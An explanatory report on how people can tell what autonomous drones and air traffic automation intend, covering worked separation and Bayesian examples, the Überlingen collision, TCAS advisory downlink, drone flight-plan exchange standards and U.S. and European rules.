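# Transparent decision-making by autonomous systems in shared airspace: how people can tell what the system intends

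## What does it mean to know what an autonomous aircraft intends?

In aviation, an autonomous system is a machine that selects its own actions, in flight or in managing traffic, with or without a human supervisor. Some are drones. Others are ground-based programs that plan routes for many drones at once or propose manoeuvres to air traffic controllers, who keep aircraft separated in controlled airspace. Shared airspace is airspace that crewed aircraft use at the same time as uncrewed or automated ones. There, a machine's manoeuvre can affect people who had no part in choosing it and may not know why the machine chose it.

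An autonomous aircraft's intent is its goal and its next planned actions, including how it will respond if conditions change. For a drone, this means a destination, a route, and whatever its software would compute if something went wrong on the way, so the word "intent" need not imply a mind.

The people with an interest in that intent have very different amounts of time to consider it. A controller has perhaps a minute to act on it, as does the pilot of a nearby aircraft, who must also keep flying. A remote supervisor may be watching several drones at once and can usually override any of them. People on the ground under the route can do little except complain afterwards. Regulators decide before the flight whether the system may fly, and investigators have weeks or months to try to reconstruct its behaviour after an accident.

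### A medical drone and a landing aircraft

Suppose a drone is carrying blood samples from a hospital in Rotterdam to a laboratory in Delft. An airport lies between the two cities, and the drone has to cross the path of an aircraft that is about to land there. The numbers, the runway layout and the drone's route are made up for illustration.

Put the drone at the centre of a map. The aircraft is 3,000 m east and 4,000 m north of it, which makes 5,000 m in a straight line, and flies south at 60 m/s. The drone flies east at 20 m/s. Leave altitude out of it. After t seconds the aircraft's position, measured from the drone, is

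east: 3000 − 20t

north: 4000 − 60t

By Pythagoras, the distance d between them satisfies

d² = (3000 − 20t)² + (4000 − 60t)² = 4000t² − 600,000t + 25,000,000

This is a parabola with its lowest point at t = 600,000 / (2 × 4000) = 75 seconds. The aircraft is then 1,500 m east and 500 m south of the drone, at a distance of √(1500² + 500²), or about 1,580 m. This is the closest point of approach, the time and distance at which the two aircraft will be nearest if neither changes course.

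A conflict is a predicted breach of the minimum separation between two aircraft. If the minimum here is 2,000 m, the drone and the aircraft are in conflict, because the gap between them will fall below that distance after about 56 seconds and stay below it for about 39 seconds.

If the drone hovers instead, the aircraft passes 3,000 m to its east after 67 seconds, well outside the minimum. The drone can set off east again at that moment, because the gap then shrinks only to about 2,850 m before it grows.

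In *Towards a unified taxonomy for algorithmic transparency* (2026), Yiyuan Zou and Clark Borst of Delft University of Technology suggest showing the closest point of approach to the people who supervise drone traffic. This is sensible, but the calculation uses only positions and velocities and assumes that neither aircraft will change course, which an autonomous system might do. The drone in the example can fly on for 50 seconds, stop 1,000 m further east, and still leave 2,000 m (ignoring the time it needs to brake). Until then, the controller's screen shows the same conflict whether the drone is about to stop or its sensors have missed the aircraft.

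### State, path, rationale and decision logic

There are four different things that somebody watching this encounter might know about the drone.

Someone who asks what an autonomous aircraft intends may want to know any of four things. The first is its present state: its position, speed, direction and mode. The second is its planned path, for example 40 more seconds east, a hover, and then on to Delft. (Some drone operators declare a coarser version before they fly, called operational intent, which gives the volumes of airspace the flight will use and when.) The third is the rationale, the reasons the system chose this path over the alternatives. For example, the software may have compared the hover with a detour to the south and rejected the detour because it would have used up the battery reserve. The fourth is the decision logic: the rules, objectives, constraints and computations that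 turn the system's inputs into an action, in this situation and in any other.

The same rationale can fit many different programs, so knowing the rationale is not the same as knowing the decision logic, though the two are easily confused. Suppose a drone has stopped because an aircraft was landing, and the pilot then abandons the landing and climbs away for another attempt, as pilots do when the runway is not clear. The planned path that the controller saw a moment ago may now be useless. Knowing why the drone stopped gives the controller some reason to expect that it will keep clear of this aircraft. But one program might hold the drone still until no aircraft is within 5 km, while another might recalculate the trade-off between delay and risk every second and send the drone on its way once the battery runs low. Both produce the same hover and the same true explanation for it, and they behave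 differently only once the pilot begins to climb away. The controller would need to know the decision logic to tell which program is flying the drone, but cannot read it with a minute to spare.

Zou and Borst argue that a supervisor of drone traffic needs to know both where each drone is going and the goals of the automated traffic manager that directs them. A drone may hover because its onboard software has detected another aircraft, or because a program on the ground is rearranging forty flights and the hover is a small part of that plan. The manoeuvre looks the same in both cases, but the explanation lies in a different system.

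### Transparency, explanation and trust

Transparency is the degree to which people can see what the system is doing, what it plans to do, and why, though not everybody uses the word this way. Andrada, Clowes and Smart, in *Varieties of Transparency*, complain that the European Commission's expert group on AI made transparency one of its seven key requirements in 2019 without defining it, and point out that the word has two nearly opposite meanings. It can mean seeing into a machine, to the processes that produce its decisions, or seeing through it, as a practised controller sees through the radar screen and attends only to the aircraft. A device can have either property without the other, and in a control room the two conflict, because a display that lets the controller see into the drone's software also draws attention away from the traffic. Even among researchers who mean "seeing into",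 Zou and Borst find no consensus on what it includes, and there are several competing models.

The US National Academies' review *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) divides transparency into two kinds, according to time. Display transparency gives a person a running understanding of what the system is doing now. Explainability covers the logic or factors behind something the system has already done or recommended. The distinction is useful but isn't strict, since the review also allows for explanations given with a decision, or even before it, when the system's designers can anticipate the question.

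An explanation is a message or display that gives the rationale for a decision. It can be as short as "Holding for landing traffic" or as long as a printout of every calculation that led to the hover, though the National Academies are unenthusiastic about the long kind. Early expert systems such as MYCIN, a medical program, explained themselves by printing the chain of rules they had followed. This helped people somewhat, but a complete trace tends to contain more than readers want, in terms they may not know. The review's committee also thinks that people with a high workload cannot take in extensive explanations, and that in fast-moving work they will mostly rely on the live display. In the example, the controller has 56 seconds before the aircraft come too close, which is enough time to read a few words but not a page.

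Short messages can also mislead. A developer could program an aircraft to send "holding for landing traffic" whenever it hovers, even when the cause is a failing motor. An explanation is faithful only if it reports what actually produced the decision, rather than just a plausible reason, and people can't tell from the wording alone whether it does.

Situation awareness means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and projecting what will happen next. The controller notices that the drone has stopped, understands that it stopped for the aircraft, and expects it to move off once the aircraft has passed. The National Academies, drawing on work by Endsley and Jones, note that there can be uncertainty at each step. The drone's position report may be old, the system may have misclassified what its sensors picked up, or the forecast of the aircraft's path may be wrong. Even without these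 problems, hovering may not achieve its purpose.

Calibrated trust means relying on a system as much as its performance warrants. If the drone's software handles crossing traffic well and abandoned landings badly, a supervisor with calibrated trust leaves it alone while the aircraft is descending and gets ready to take over when it starts to climb. More trust is therefore not always better. The National Academies use a model by Lee and See in which trust comes from how a system makes people feel, its resemblance to something familiar, and an understanding of how it reasons. Trust based on resemblance is a worry in aviation because people can trust a message in perfect radio phraseology as they would trust a pilot, regardless of its content. The review also cites studies in which explanations increased trust although they gave people no substantive new information. Higher trust after explanations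 are added is therefore not enough to show that the explanations helped.

Authors use "explainability" and "interpretability" in conflicting ways. The National Academies define explainability as the ability to give satisfactory, accurate and efficient explanations of a system's results. They apply "interpretable" to white-box models, whose workings people can inspect directly, but in the same passage they also write of providing interpretability to black-box systems, whose workings people cannot inspect. Zou and Borst describe explainable AI as an effort to build models that people readily understand, which other authors would call interpretable models. They then list among its products LIME and SHAP, two techniques for explaining the outputs of an existing model. It is best to ignore the label and check whether people can read the model itself or only an account of it that a second program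 has generated.

### Who decides today

In crewed aviation, people still make the decisions, at least formally. The most prominent new tool is SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories), which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the agency that runs American air traffic control, began using around Washington on 21 September 2026. It combines about 200 data streams, including weather and traffic, to predict congestion and recommend routes and schedules. According to AVweb's *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*, FAA specialists in Washington analyse the output and send their recommendations to a national command centre, which forwards them to individual facilities, where local managers decide whether to act. Controllers keep aircraft apart as before. Phillip Buckendorf, whose company Air Space Intelligence makes the software, makes a stronger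 claim in KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?*, saying that "the machine never makes a decision."

This is a fair statement about authority, but how much it leaves people to decide depends on how often managers reject a recommendation and what they know when they do. On 10 November the FAA extended SMART to all 22 of the centres that handle traffic between airports. It reported that the tool had so far helped to reroute 180 flights, fewer than four a day, saving an average of ten minutes each. The expansion came 50 days into a planned 90-day validation. In a letter, 24 House Democrats complained about this and asked how the agency measures the reliability and use of the recommendations. According to MeriTalk's *FAA Chief Says SMART Tool Is Still in Validation*, the FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, told a House subcommittee on 1 December that the agency was still validating SMART,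 now with airlines that want better routes for the flight plans they submit. He said the agency had kept the software separate from the systems that controllers use. When asked for the benchmarks that would show the tool was ready to expand, he named none. Without such benchmarks, it is hard for anyone outside the agency to say how much trust in SMART would be justified.

The German Aerospace Center (DLR) has gone further, in simulation. Its LOKI project on collaboration between people and AI in aviation (April 2022 to March 2026, according to Bruder, 2024) produced a digital controller called DIRC. DIRC makes recommendations and can also perform some control tasks itself. It and the human controller agree on who does what as traffic changes. DLR's *AI opens up new possibilities for air traffic control and the cockpit* (2026) reports that such pairs handled up to 25 per cent more traffic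 than the maximum now specified for a sector, the block of airspace that a controller team manages. DLR announced this figure without giving the number of participating controllers or separation losses, so it is better evidence that the idea works in a simulator than that it is safe.

Two controllers now manage a sector together, but DLR's *AI-Driven Automation and Flexibility for Air Traffic Control* gives single-controller operations as an aim. The motive is partly financial. *Cost-Effectiveness of the "Digital Air Traffic Controller"* estimates that delays from air traffic control constraints in Europe, above all staff shortages, cost airlines around €1.9 billion a year. A controller can ask a colleague why they have just turned an aircraft, but one working with DIRC instead would have to rely on whatever explanation the designers have built into the display. LOKI also built an assistant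 for pilots, which suggests alternative routes and airports when time is short. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DLR studies human-AI collaboration for future flight operations* reports that the pilots asked for similar explanations, with enough context to understand why the system recommended a course of action and what its limitations were.

Designers plan to automate drone traffic more than any other air traffic. Uncrewed traffic management (UTM) is the largely automated set of services that plan and separate drone flights. Europe's version is called U-space, China has its own, and there is no universal standard yet. According to Zou and Borst, all the versions rely on high levels of automation because people could not steer so many drones by hand. Zou and Borst expect a central algorithm to plan paths that keep the drones clear of crewed aircraft. They still want a human supervisor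 in the controlled airspace around airports, since no automation is fully safe and reliable yet. Under that arrangement, the medical drone hovers because a program on the ground has changed its route. A supervisor is watching the program, but the controller responsible for the landing aircraft may have had no say in the change.

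## Why do people sharing the sky need reasons as well as flight paths?

A controller who had no say in a drone's change of route can still watch the drone. The argument for also giving the controller a reason is that one movement can fit several intentions, which lead to different next moves. A controller who knows the reason has a better idea of which move to expect.

### One movement, several intentions

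Airliners already carry a device that predicts collisions from the movement of other aircraft alone. When a collision looks possible, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) issues a resolution advisory, which usually instructs the pilots to climb, descend or limit their vertical speed. Its calculations use the other aircraft's distance, bearing, closing speed, altitude and vertical speed, but not the altitude at which its crew plans to level off. TCAS therefore cannot distinguish an aircraft climbing fast to a level 1,000 feet below another from one that is about to climb straight through. *TCAS RA Display to Controllers* (2017), a study by Belgium's air traffic control provider, Belgocontrol, cites a finding from the Maastricht control centre that 75 per cent of resolution advisories were unnecessary. The study attributes most of them to fast climbs and descents that would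 have ended at the next level.

These false alarms show that movement can be ambiguous, but knowing the other aircraft's planned altitude would have been enough to prevent them, even without knowing why it was climbing.

Suppose the medical drone turns away from the approach path. It may be yielding, and will cross after the aircraft lands, or it may be diverting to a nearer landing site because its battery is low. A controller with a second aircraft three minutes behind the first might want the drone to wait for both. A yielding drone can probably do that, but one with a low battery can't and needs a clear route to the ground.

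Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the size of the problem. The numbers here are illustrative. Before the drone moves, the controller thinks it will yield with probability 0.7 and divert with probability 0.3. A yielding drone makes this particular turn with probability 0.8, and a diverting one with probability 0.6. After the turn, the probability that the drone is yielding is

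P(yield | turn) = (0.8 × 0.7) / (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.3) = 0.56 / 0.74 ≈ 0.76

After the turn, the controller's belief that the drone intends to yield has risen only from 0.70 to 0.76, because the drone would be almost as likely to turn if it had the other intention. The turn will remain ambiguous unless the drone's designers choose a movement meant to reveal its goal.

Then a message arrives: "low battery". Suppose the software sends it in 95 per cent of diversions and, by mistake, in 5 per cent of yields, whichever way the drone happens to turn. The probability of a diversion was 0.24 after the turn. It is now

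P(divert | turn, message) = (0.95 × 0.243) / (0.95 × 0.243 + 0.05 × 0.757) ≈ 0.86

In 1,000 encounters, the drone turns 740 times, 560 to yield and 180 to divert. A controller who always assumes that a turning drone is yielding will be wrong 180 times, or in 24 per cent of the turns. With the message, the controller can assume a diversion when it arrives and a yield when it doesn't. The controller will then be wrong in the 28 yields with a false message and the 9 diversions without one, a total of 37 errors, or 5 per cent of the turns.

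The improvement depends on when the software sends the message, not on how clear the wording is. If the software also sent "low battery" in half the cases where the drone was yielding, 280 of the 451 messages would be false, and the controller would do better to keep assuming that the drone was yielding.

In this example, the controller could have told the two cases apart without a reason if the drone had transmitted its whole planned path, and for many encounters the path is all that anybody needs. But a path is only a plan for present circumstances. Suppose one drone diverts because its battery is low and another because the laboratory has closed, and both transmit the same path to the same landing site. If an ambulance helicopter then needs the airspace, the drone diverted by the closure can circle for ten minutes and the other can't. The controller needs a reason, even one of two words,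 to know which drone can wait.

### The collision over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev 154 flying from Moscow to Barcelona collided with a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on both aircraft. BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the official German inquiry, describes how their paths crossed at right angles at about 36,000 feet. A single controller in Zurich was responsible for both aircraft.

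Both aircraft had TCAS. When two aircraft with TCAS are in danger of colliding, their systems coordinate so that one crew gets an instruction to climb and the other to descend. The coordination worked that night, but the controller had already given an instruction of his own.

| Time (UTC) | Boeing | Tupolev | Controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic | |
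| 21:34:49 | | | Begins telling the Tupolev to descend |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS: "descend" | TCAS: "climb", as the crew starts to descend | |
| 21:35:03 | Descending | Descending | Repeats the instruction to the Tupolev |
| 21:35:10 | TCAS: "increase descent" | | |
| 21:35:19 | Crew reports a TCAS descent by radio | | Does not hear the report |
| 21:35:24 | | TCAS: "increase climb" | |
| 21:35:32 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet | |

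In the Tupolev, the copilot pointed out that the TCAS advisory was to climb. The instructor in command answered that the controller was guiding them down, and they kept descending. The Tupolev's operations manual described TCAS in a way that gave air traffic control the highest priority in avoiding collisions. The Boeing's crew followed their own TCAS advisory to descend, so both aircraft were descending at the same time.

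The controller was working alone because his colleague had gone to rest, a practice that managers had tolerated for years. He was moving between two workstations with separate radio frequencies, one of which he was using for a delayed Airbus. He did not know that maintenance work had disabled the visual conflict alert on his screen. An audible alert sounded at 21:35:00, but nobody in the room heard it. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the conflict and tried eleven times to phone him, but the maintenance had also put the direct lines out of service.

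The controller saw that the Tupolev had started to descend, as he had asked, and turned back to the Airbus. He had no automatic link showing that TCAS had instructed the Boeing to descend too, so he depended on its crew to report this by radio. The Boeing's captain was flying alone when the advisory came, and the frequency was busy, so the crew didn't make the report until 23 seconds later. Both pilots spoke at once, which made the first part unintelligible, and a call from the Airbus on the other workstation drowned out the rest.

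The controller knew the Boeing's original plan, which was to stay level at 36,000 feet, but not the new path TCAS had given it or the reason for the change. Überlingen is good evidence that an observer can be badly misled when an automated system changes an aircraft's plan. It doesn't show whether observers need the reason as well as the path, because he could have learned from either one that the Boeing was descending.

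It is also doubtful that a display of the advisories would have helped much that night. The controller's first instruction began seven seconds before the first advisories. A fast display might have stopped him from repeating it at 21:35:03, but only if he had been looking at the right screen. BFU named the late detection of the conflict and the Tupolev's descent against its advisory as the immediate causes, and inconsistent rules for TCAS and the night staffing among the systemic ones. It did not list the missing display as a cause, but it did recommend that ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, start developing a way to send the advisories to controllers automatically.

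### What happened to the proposal

Specialists call this proposal RA downlink, where RA stands for "resolution advisory". The need for it remained after Überlingen. *RA Downlink* (2025), an article in the online aviation safety encyclopaedia SKYbrary, cites studies from 2009 in which pilots reported only 48 per cent of the advisories that told them to climb or descend. According to Belgocontrol, a controller who relies on pilots' reports learns of an advisory after 29 seconds on average. With an automatic link, the controller would know within 8.9 seconds in 95 per cent of cases.

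EUROCONTROL, which coordinates air traffic management across Europe, tested the idea in late 2005 with 12 controllers from four European control centres, who worked with and without simplified advisories on their screens (*RADE-2A Experimental Report*, 2007). SKYbrary reports that across this and related simulations in 2005 and 2006, the display improved controllers' awareness of the situation and made them less likely to instruct an aircraft that was following an advisory. Researchers had worried that controllers would stare at the alert and neglect other traffic, but they found no sign of this. EUROCONTROL concluded from its wider study in 2007 that the link was technically feasible and might improve safety, but it lacked the data to estimate by how much.

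Later work did not fill the gap. *Display and use of ACAS resolution advisory downlink* (2014), from SESAR JU, the European Union's air traffic research partnership, reports simulations at Langen in Germany that confirmed the idea was feasible. The simulations did not settle which procedure controllers should follow, what the display should look like or how much it would contribute to safety. The simulator could not reproduce authentic advisories, so the researchers collected no quantitative results.

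Belgocontrol found that by 2017 Hungary, the Czech Republic and Luxembourg were displaying the advisories, France and the United States had decided against it, and Britain's regulator had forbidden it. Tokyo, Belfast and Cardiff had installed the function and switched it off. One explanation was that controllers already had too many alerts on crowded screens. SKYbrary's article, last revised in March 2025, still describes the function as one that only some providers use.

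The international federation of controllers' associations raised a better objection than clutter. When a pilot reports an advisory by radio, the controller learns that there is an advisory, that the crew is following it and that the aircraft is leaving its assigned path. The federation argued that an automatic message confirms none of this. Even if the message reliably shows that TCAS has issued an advisory, it can't show what the crew will do. At Überlingen, the message would have shown "climb" beside an aircraft that was descending. A controller could have seen from the altitude reading that something was wrong, but not that the crew had chosen to obey the controller instead of the advisory.

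Showing advisories to controllers also creates a legal problem. Under ICAO's procedures, controllers remain responsible for separating an aircraft until its pilot reports an advisory or it leaves its assigned path to follow one. A controller who sees an advisory on the screen must keep issuing instructions until then, knowing that the next one may contradict TCAS. Lawyers from EUROCONTROL and the German air traffic control provider suggested ending that responsibility as soon as the controller was "informed" of an advisory by any means. Belgocontrol's study rejected this because pilots would not know which control centres had the display, and so would not know whether anybody was still separating them. It recommended keeping the display in Belgium for information only, with the sound off.

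Some of these objections are weaker for autonomous drones. A drone that carries out its own decisions has no crew to overrule them, so a message about its decision is a better guide to what will happen next than a TCAS advisory. (Airbus has moved its A380 and A350 in this direction by letting them follow advisories automatically.) The question of responsibility remains, because somebody has to decide in advance what a controller should do, or stop doing, after reading "diverting, low battery".

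### Predictability through rules

Pilots of crewed aircraft rarely explain their manoeuvres to one another, and usually don't need to. Under ICAO's right-of-way rules, the aircraft with the right of way keeps its heading and speed, and the other gives way. Further rules stop pilots from improvising. The ACAS II Bulletin, a safety newsletter on collision avoidance, tells them not to turn or change altitude just because they have seen another aircraft on the TCAS traffic display. Once a pilot reports a resolution advisory, controllers must not try to change the aircraft's flight path until the pilot reports that the conflict is over.

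Überlingen is evidence for this approach, because nobody would have had to explain anything if the Tupolev's crew had kept to a rule of following TCAS. TCAS gives the two crews complementary instructions, so a pilot told to climb can infer, without any message from the other crew, that they have very probably been told to descend. The Tupolev's crew did not take this into account. EUROCONTROL's simulations for the investigation found that the aircraft would have passed safely if both crews had followed their first advisories accurately. BFU's earliest recommendation, three months after the collision, was therefore that pilots should follow a resolution advisory whatever the controller says, unless it is too dangerous to do so.

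In the drone example, a rule can also help the controller predict a diversion better than a message can. Suppose regulators required drones to yield by hovering, so that only 2 per cent of yielding drones turned instead. Out of 1,000 encounters, 14 drones would turn to yield and 180 would turn to divert. A turn alone would then raise the probability of a diversion to 93 per cent, compared with 86 per cent for the turn and the message together without the rule. The controller would not need to read a message or depend on the drone's software to give faithful explanations.

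This argument is convincing for routine encounters. If every drone hovers to let aircraft land, a controller who sees one hovering beside the approach path doesn't need to be told why. Designers should make behaviour simple where they can before they add explanations.

The rules are a less reliable guide to what an aircraft will do when something breaks. A drone with a failing motor may be unable to hover, even if the rules require it. The rules for crewed aircraft allow for such cases. The right-of-way rule does not relieve a pilot of the duty to avoid a collision, and pilots may disregard an advisory that would endanger the aircraft. A short reason is most useful when an aircraft departs from a rule, because an observer can't tell from the rule which exception applies. People also need to have the same rules to predict what others will do. The BFU found that the regulations on TCAS in 2002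 were incomplete and partly contradictory, so two qualified crews could each believe they were following the correct procedure.

A drone's actions are harder to predict when its goals compete. The medical drone should keep away from the landing aircraft, avoid flying over crowds, save its battery and deliver the blood before it spoils. A published order of priority would settle any conflict, provided the software actually followed that order. Many planning programs instead add up the penalties for each option, like the one that sends the hovering drone on its way once the battery runs low, so the controller can know every goal and still not know when one will outweigh another.

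A system that follows fixed rules can still be hard to predict if it has enough of them. In the 1990s, the American researchers Nadine Sarter and David Woods studied "automation surprises" in airline cockpits, when an aircraft did something its own crew did not expect. Autopilots follow fixed rules, and airline pilots train extensively on them. But an autopilot has many modes, each with different rules, and it can change mode without the pilot doing anything, for example as the aircraft nears a selected altitude. The change may appear only as a few letters on a display, and a pilot who misses it goes on predicting the aircraft's behaviour from the wrong rules. A controller on the ground is in a worse position because they can't see those letters. Still, the mode is part of the aircraft's present state, so the remedy may be to display it more clearly rather than to explain the aircraft's choices.

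Software that has learned its behaviour from data may have no short list of rules to publish. People can judge it by its past behaviour, but this is a weak guide to new situations, and an update can change the behaviour suddenly. Designers can reduce the problem by placing fixed limits around the learned part, such as a ban on coming within 2,000 m of an aircraft on approach. If the limit works, the controller can rely on it without knowing what else the drone will do.

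### Predicting a system and trusting it

People can predict what a system will do without trusting it. In *Trustworthy Airspaces of the Future*, a study based on interviews with 13 experts on drones and drone traffic management, Cameron, McBride and colleagues (2024) define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to someone else's actions, in the expectation that they will do something that matters to you. They argue that a drone traffic system earns trust by showing its ability, integrity and benevolence. A drone that always brakes two seconds too late lacks ability, but a controller who knows this can predict its path and keep other aircraft out of its way. In experiments, air traffic controllers have understood what an automated agent was doing and still not trusted it.

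The same study suggests that people should be able to tell who is operating a drone, what it is doing, why and how. Its example of "why" is that the drone is flying for a healthcare provider. Knowing this purpose might well make people under the route more willing to accept the noise, but it would not help the controller predict whether the drone will wait for a second aircraft.

As the National Academies warned, higher trust does not show that an explanation has helped. In *Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement*, Sadler, Battiste and colleagues gave 12 airline pilots a program that recommended airports for aircraft that could not land at their destination. When the program explained more, the pilots trusted it more and were less likely to check its recommendations. The program always recommended the airport it calculated to be the best available, so the experiment couldn't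 show whether the pilots would have caught a bad recommendation.

A good explanation will sometimes rightly lower trust. Suppose the medical drone is still hovering and transmitting "holding for landing traffic" two minutes after the aircraft has landed and left the runway. The controller can predict that the drone will stay where it is, but also has good reason to think the drone's sensors or traffic data are wrong.

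## What can other airspace users learn about a drone's intentions today?

The message "holding for landing traffic" is a hypothetical example. Real drones share some information with people who can't see the operator's screen, mostly where they are and which airspace their operators have booked. Operators don't share the reasons for a drone's actions, except in some emergencies.

### How operators exchange plans

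Drone operators exchange operational intents through service suppliers, companies whose software handles the operators' flight plans. A large operator can be its own supplier. The suppliers' computers communicate directly under a technical standard, F3548. ASTM International (2022), which publishes the standard, intends to extend it to more complex planning and perhaps to some decisions made in flight.

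Suppose another company also wants to fly a parcel drone over a park on the medical drone's route, well away from the airport. The times and sizes here are illustrative. The parcel company plans first. Its supplier declares a volume, a box of air over the park at heights between 80 and 110 m, and the drone will be somewhere inside it between 10:06 and 10:09. The supplier then registers the flight in a shared index, which lists a rough place and time and the name of the supplier that has the details.

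A few minutes later, the hospital's supplier plans to use the airspace over the same park, from 60 to 120 m, between 10:04 and 10:07. It searches the index, finds the parcel flight and requests that flight's exact volume from the other supplier. Two volumes overlap only if they share ground, height and time. These two overlap over the park, between 80 and 110 m, from 10:06 to 10:07.

The hospital's supplier has to replan, because the parcel company booked first and neither flight has priority. If the medical drone leaves a minute earlier, it will be over the park from 10:03 to 10:06 and gone when the parcel drone's time begins. It could also leave five minutes later, or fly around the park. The supplier submits the new plan to the index with proof that it has seen the latest version of every neighbouring plan. If one of those plans has since changed, the index rejects the submission and the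 supplier has to check again. This prevents two suppliers from booking the same air at the same moment without noticing.

Reservations can overlap even when no collision is predicted. If the park is 600 m across, the medical drone needs 30 seconds to cross it at 20 m/s, but its supplier has reserved three minutes to allow for wind and a late departure. Reserving airspace this way keeps drones apart without anyone calculating a closest point of approach, but it leaves most of the reserved air empty most of the time.

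Once the drone is flying, its supplier compares its position with the plan. If the drone strays outside its volume, the supplier changes the flight's status to "nonconforming" and notifies suppliers with flights nearby. If the drone can't get back to its plan, the status becomes "contingent", and the supplier publishes the volumes that the drone may now enter. An operator must have an accepted plan before it can report a deviation from that plan. The InterUSS project, which develops and tests software for the standard, checks that nobody can register a new flight directly in either state.

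The parcel company would then know that the medical drone was off its plan and roughly where it might go, but not whether the drone had a failing motor or was avoiding a helicopter. The closest thing to a reason in the shared plan is a priority number, which can show that one flight outranks another but not why the drone turned left.

Operators already use this system commercially. In Unmanned Airspace's *The FAA's BVLOS NPRM*, Reinaldo Negron, who runs traffic management at the delivery company Wing, says operators rely on it every day in five American states. *Flytrex scales shared airspace framework for drone deliveries* (2026), a press release in sUAS News, reports nearly 10,000 flights a month that overlap with those of other operators. Flight plans can overlap without the drones coming close to each other, so this figure measures how busy the system is, not how many collisions it has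 prevented.

Most pilots and controllers are outside the exchange of operational intents. In Wing's *A conversation with Mike Glasgow*, Glasgow, co-chair of the group behind the standard, explains that suppliers share these intents when their flights are close together. He lists crewed flights among the things to add later.

### What the law requires

European law requires a version of this exchange wherever a country designates U-space airspace. Under the European Commission's Implementing Regulation 2021/664, which has applied since January 2023, a drone operator needs authorisation for each flight. The request must include the planned trajectory, the drone's endurance and the procedure it will follow if it loses its control link. During the flight, the operator's U-space service provider shares the drone's identity, position, course, speed and emergency status over a network. Providers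 must also tell drone operators about other known traffic, including crewed aircraft.

Around airports, U-space also lets a controller temporarily close part of the drone airspace to keep drones away from aircraft under air traffic control. In the Rotterdam example, the controller could close the approach path before the medical drone reached it. The drone would hover at the boundary, and the controller would know that the closure was the reason. This works well for a single landing aircraft, but at a busy airport it would hold up drones for much of the day.

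The United States has no equivalent in force. In August 2025, the FAA proposed one, called Part 108, for drones that fly beyond their operator's sight. The final version went to the White House for review on 10 July 2026 and was still under review on 3 December, four days before the legal deadline (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). The FAA had not made the contents public when the review began (Harrison, 2026, *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*), so the final duties may differ from the proposed ones.

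According to TTP's *FAA's BVLOS NPRM*, the FAA's proposed rule would require operators to coordinate their plans and monitor deviations from them in controlled airspace and over more densely populated areas. FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* adds that drones would carry lights and broadcast their identity, and that operators would need procedures for lost communications. Operators would also have to record the purpose of every flight. That record would come closer to explaining the flight than anything the drone transmits, but it would stay in the operator's files, where a passing pilot could not read it.

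The most disputed part of the proposal concerns who gives way. At present, small drones must yield to all other aircraft, as GAO's *Transforming Aviation* (2026), a report by the US Congress's audit office, explains. The proposal would give Part 108 drones the right of way over a crewed aircraft unless the aircraft

- is broadcasting its position electronically,
- is taking off or landing at an airport or heliport,
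- is in the controlled airspace around a large or medium-sized airport (Class B or C), or
- is flying over one of the most densely populated areas.

The FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026), a notice reopening the consultation, reports that more than half of about 3,100 comments discussed this proposal. Many commenters complained that rules varying from place to place would cause confusion.

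Which aircraft has the right of way can depend on whether a transmitter in the crewed aircraft is working. A pilot whose transmitter has failed without warning will expect the drone to yield, but the drone may not detect the aircraft and, away from airports and cities, would have the right of way. In its notice, the FAA asks whether existing devices can alert users when they fail, and what the drawbacks of requiring this would be.

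### What aircraft broadcast

The transmitter is usually ADS-B Out (Automatic Dependent Surveillance-Broadcast), which sends an aircraft's GPS position, altitude and velocity at least once a second to anyone with a receiver. Radar updates a position only every 5 to 12 seconds, according to GAO. Many airliners also transmit the altitude the crew has selected on the autopilot, which reveals a little of the planned path.

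Drones mostly receive ADS-B broadcasts without sending their own. By December 2025, the FAA had granted more than 1,000 waivers for flights beyond the operator's sight, and most relied on receiving these broadcasts. But FAA rules generally bar drones from transmitting ADS-B, partly because so many drones could saturate the frequencies. Cameron and colleagues cite a forecast of up to 65,000 drone flights an hour in a large city by 2035. Even a tenth of that traffic would explain why the FAA doesn't want every drone transmitting each second on a channel that airliners need.

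So the medical drone can track the landing aircraft, but the aircraft's pilots receive nothing from the drone. The FAA wants a new technology that would let drones and other aircraft communicate with each other. GAO found that the FAA had not set out who would do what, or by when.

Drones have their own broadcast, called Remote ID, which works much like a number plate. In the United States, a drone with built-in Remote ID transmits an identifier, its position and velocity, its control station's position, the time and any emergency status. A nearby phone can pick this up, but a pilot several kilometres away is unlikely to. In a separate report, GAO recommended that the FAA find a way to provide drones' location and status over a network in real time.

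| Source | Who receives it | Main contents | Closest thing to a reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADS-B Out | Anyone with a receiver | Identity, position, altitude, velocity | Emergency code |
| Remote ID | Anyone nearby with a suitable phone or receiver | Drone identifier, position, velocity, control station | Emergency status |
| Operational intent | Service suppliers with flights nearby | Volumes, times, flight status | Priority number, "contingent" status |
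| U-space flight request | The operator's service supplier | Trajectory, endurance, lost-link procedure | Type of flight |

Little of this would distinguish the drone diverted by a closed laboratory from the one with a low battery, since both can report the same position and speed and declare the same volumes. The endurance in a U-space request might help, but the operator filed it before take-off, so it won't show that a battery is failing now. Unless the operator declares an emergency, nobody outside the operation can tell which drone can wait. Even then, the Remote ID message gives only a status, not what is wrong.

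### When the control link fails

An operator can sometimes make a drone's intent known before anything goes wrong. The best example is the procedure a drone follows if it loses its control link, the radio connection to its remote pilot. The operator loads this procedure in advance, such as holding position for two minutes and then returning to the starting point at a fixed height. Military Aerospace's *Why can’t large drones just fly with regular air traffic?* explains that controllers can then plan around the course they expect the aircraft to follow.

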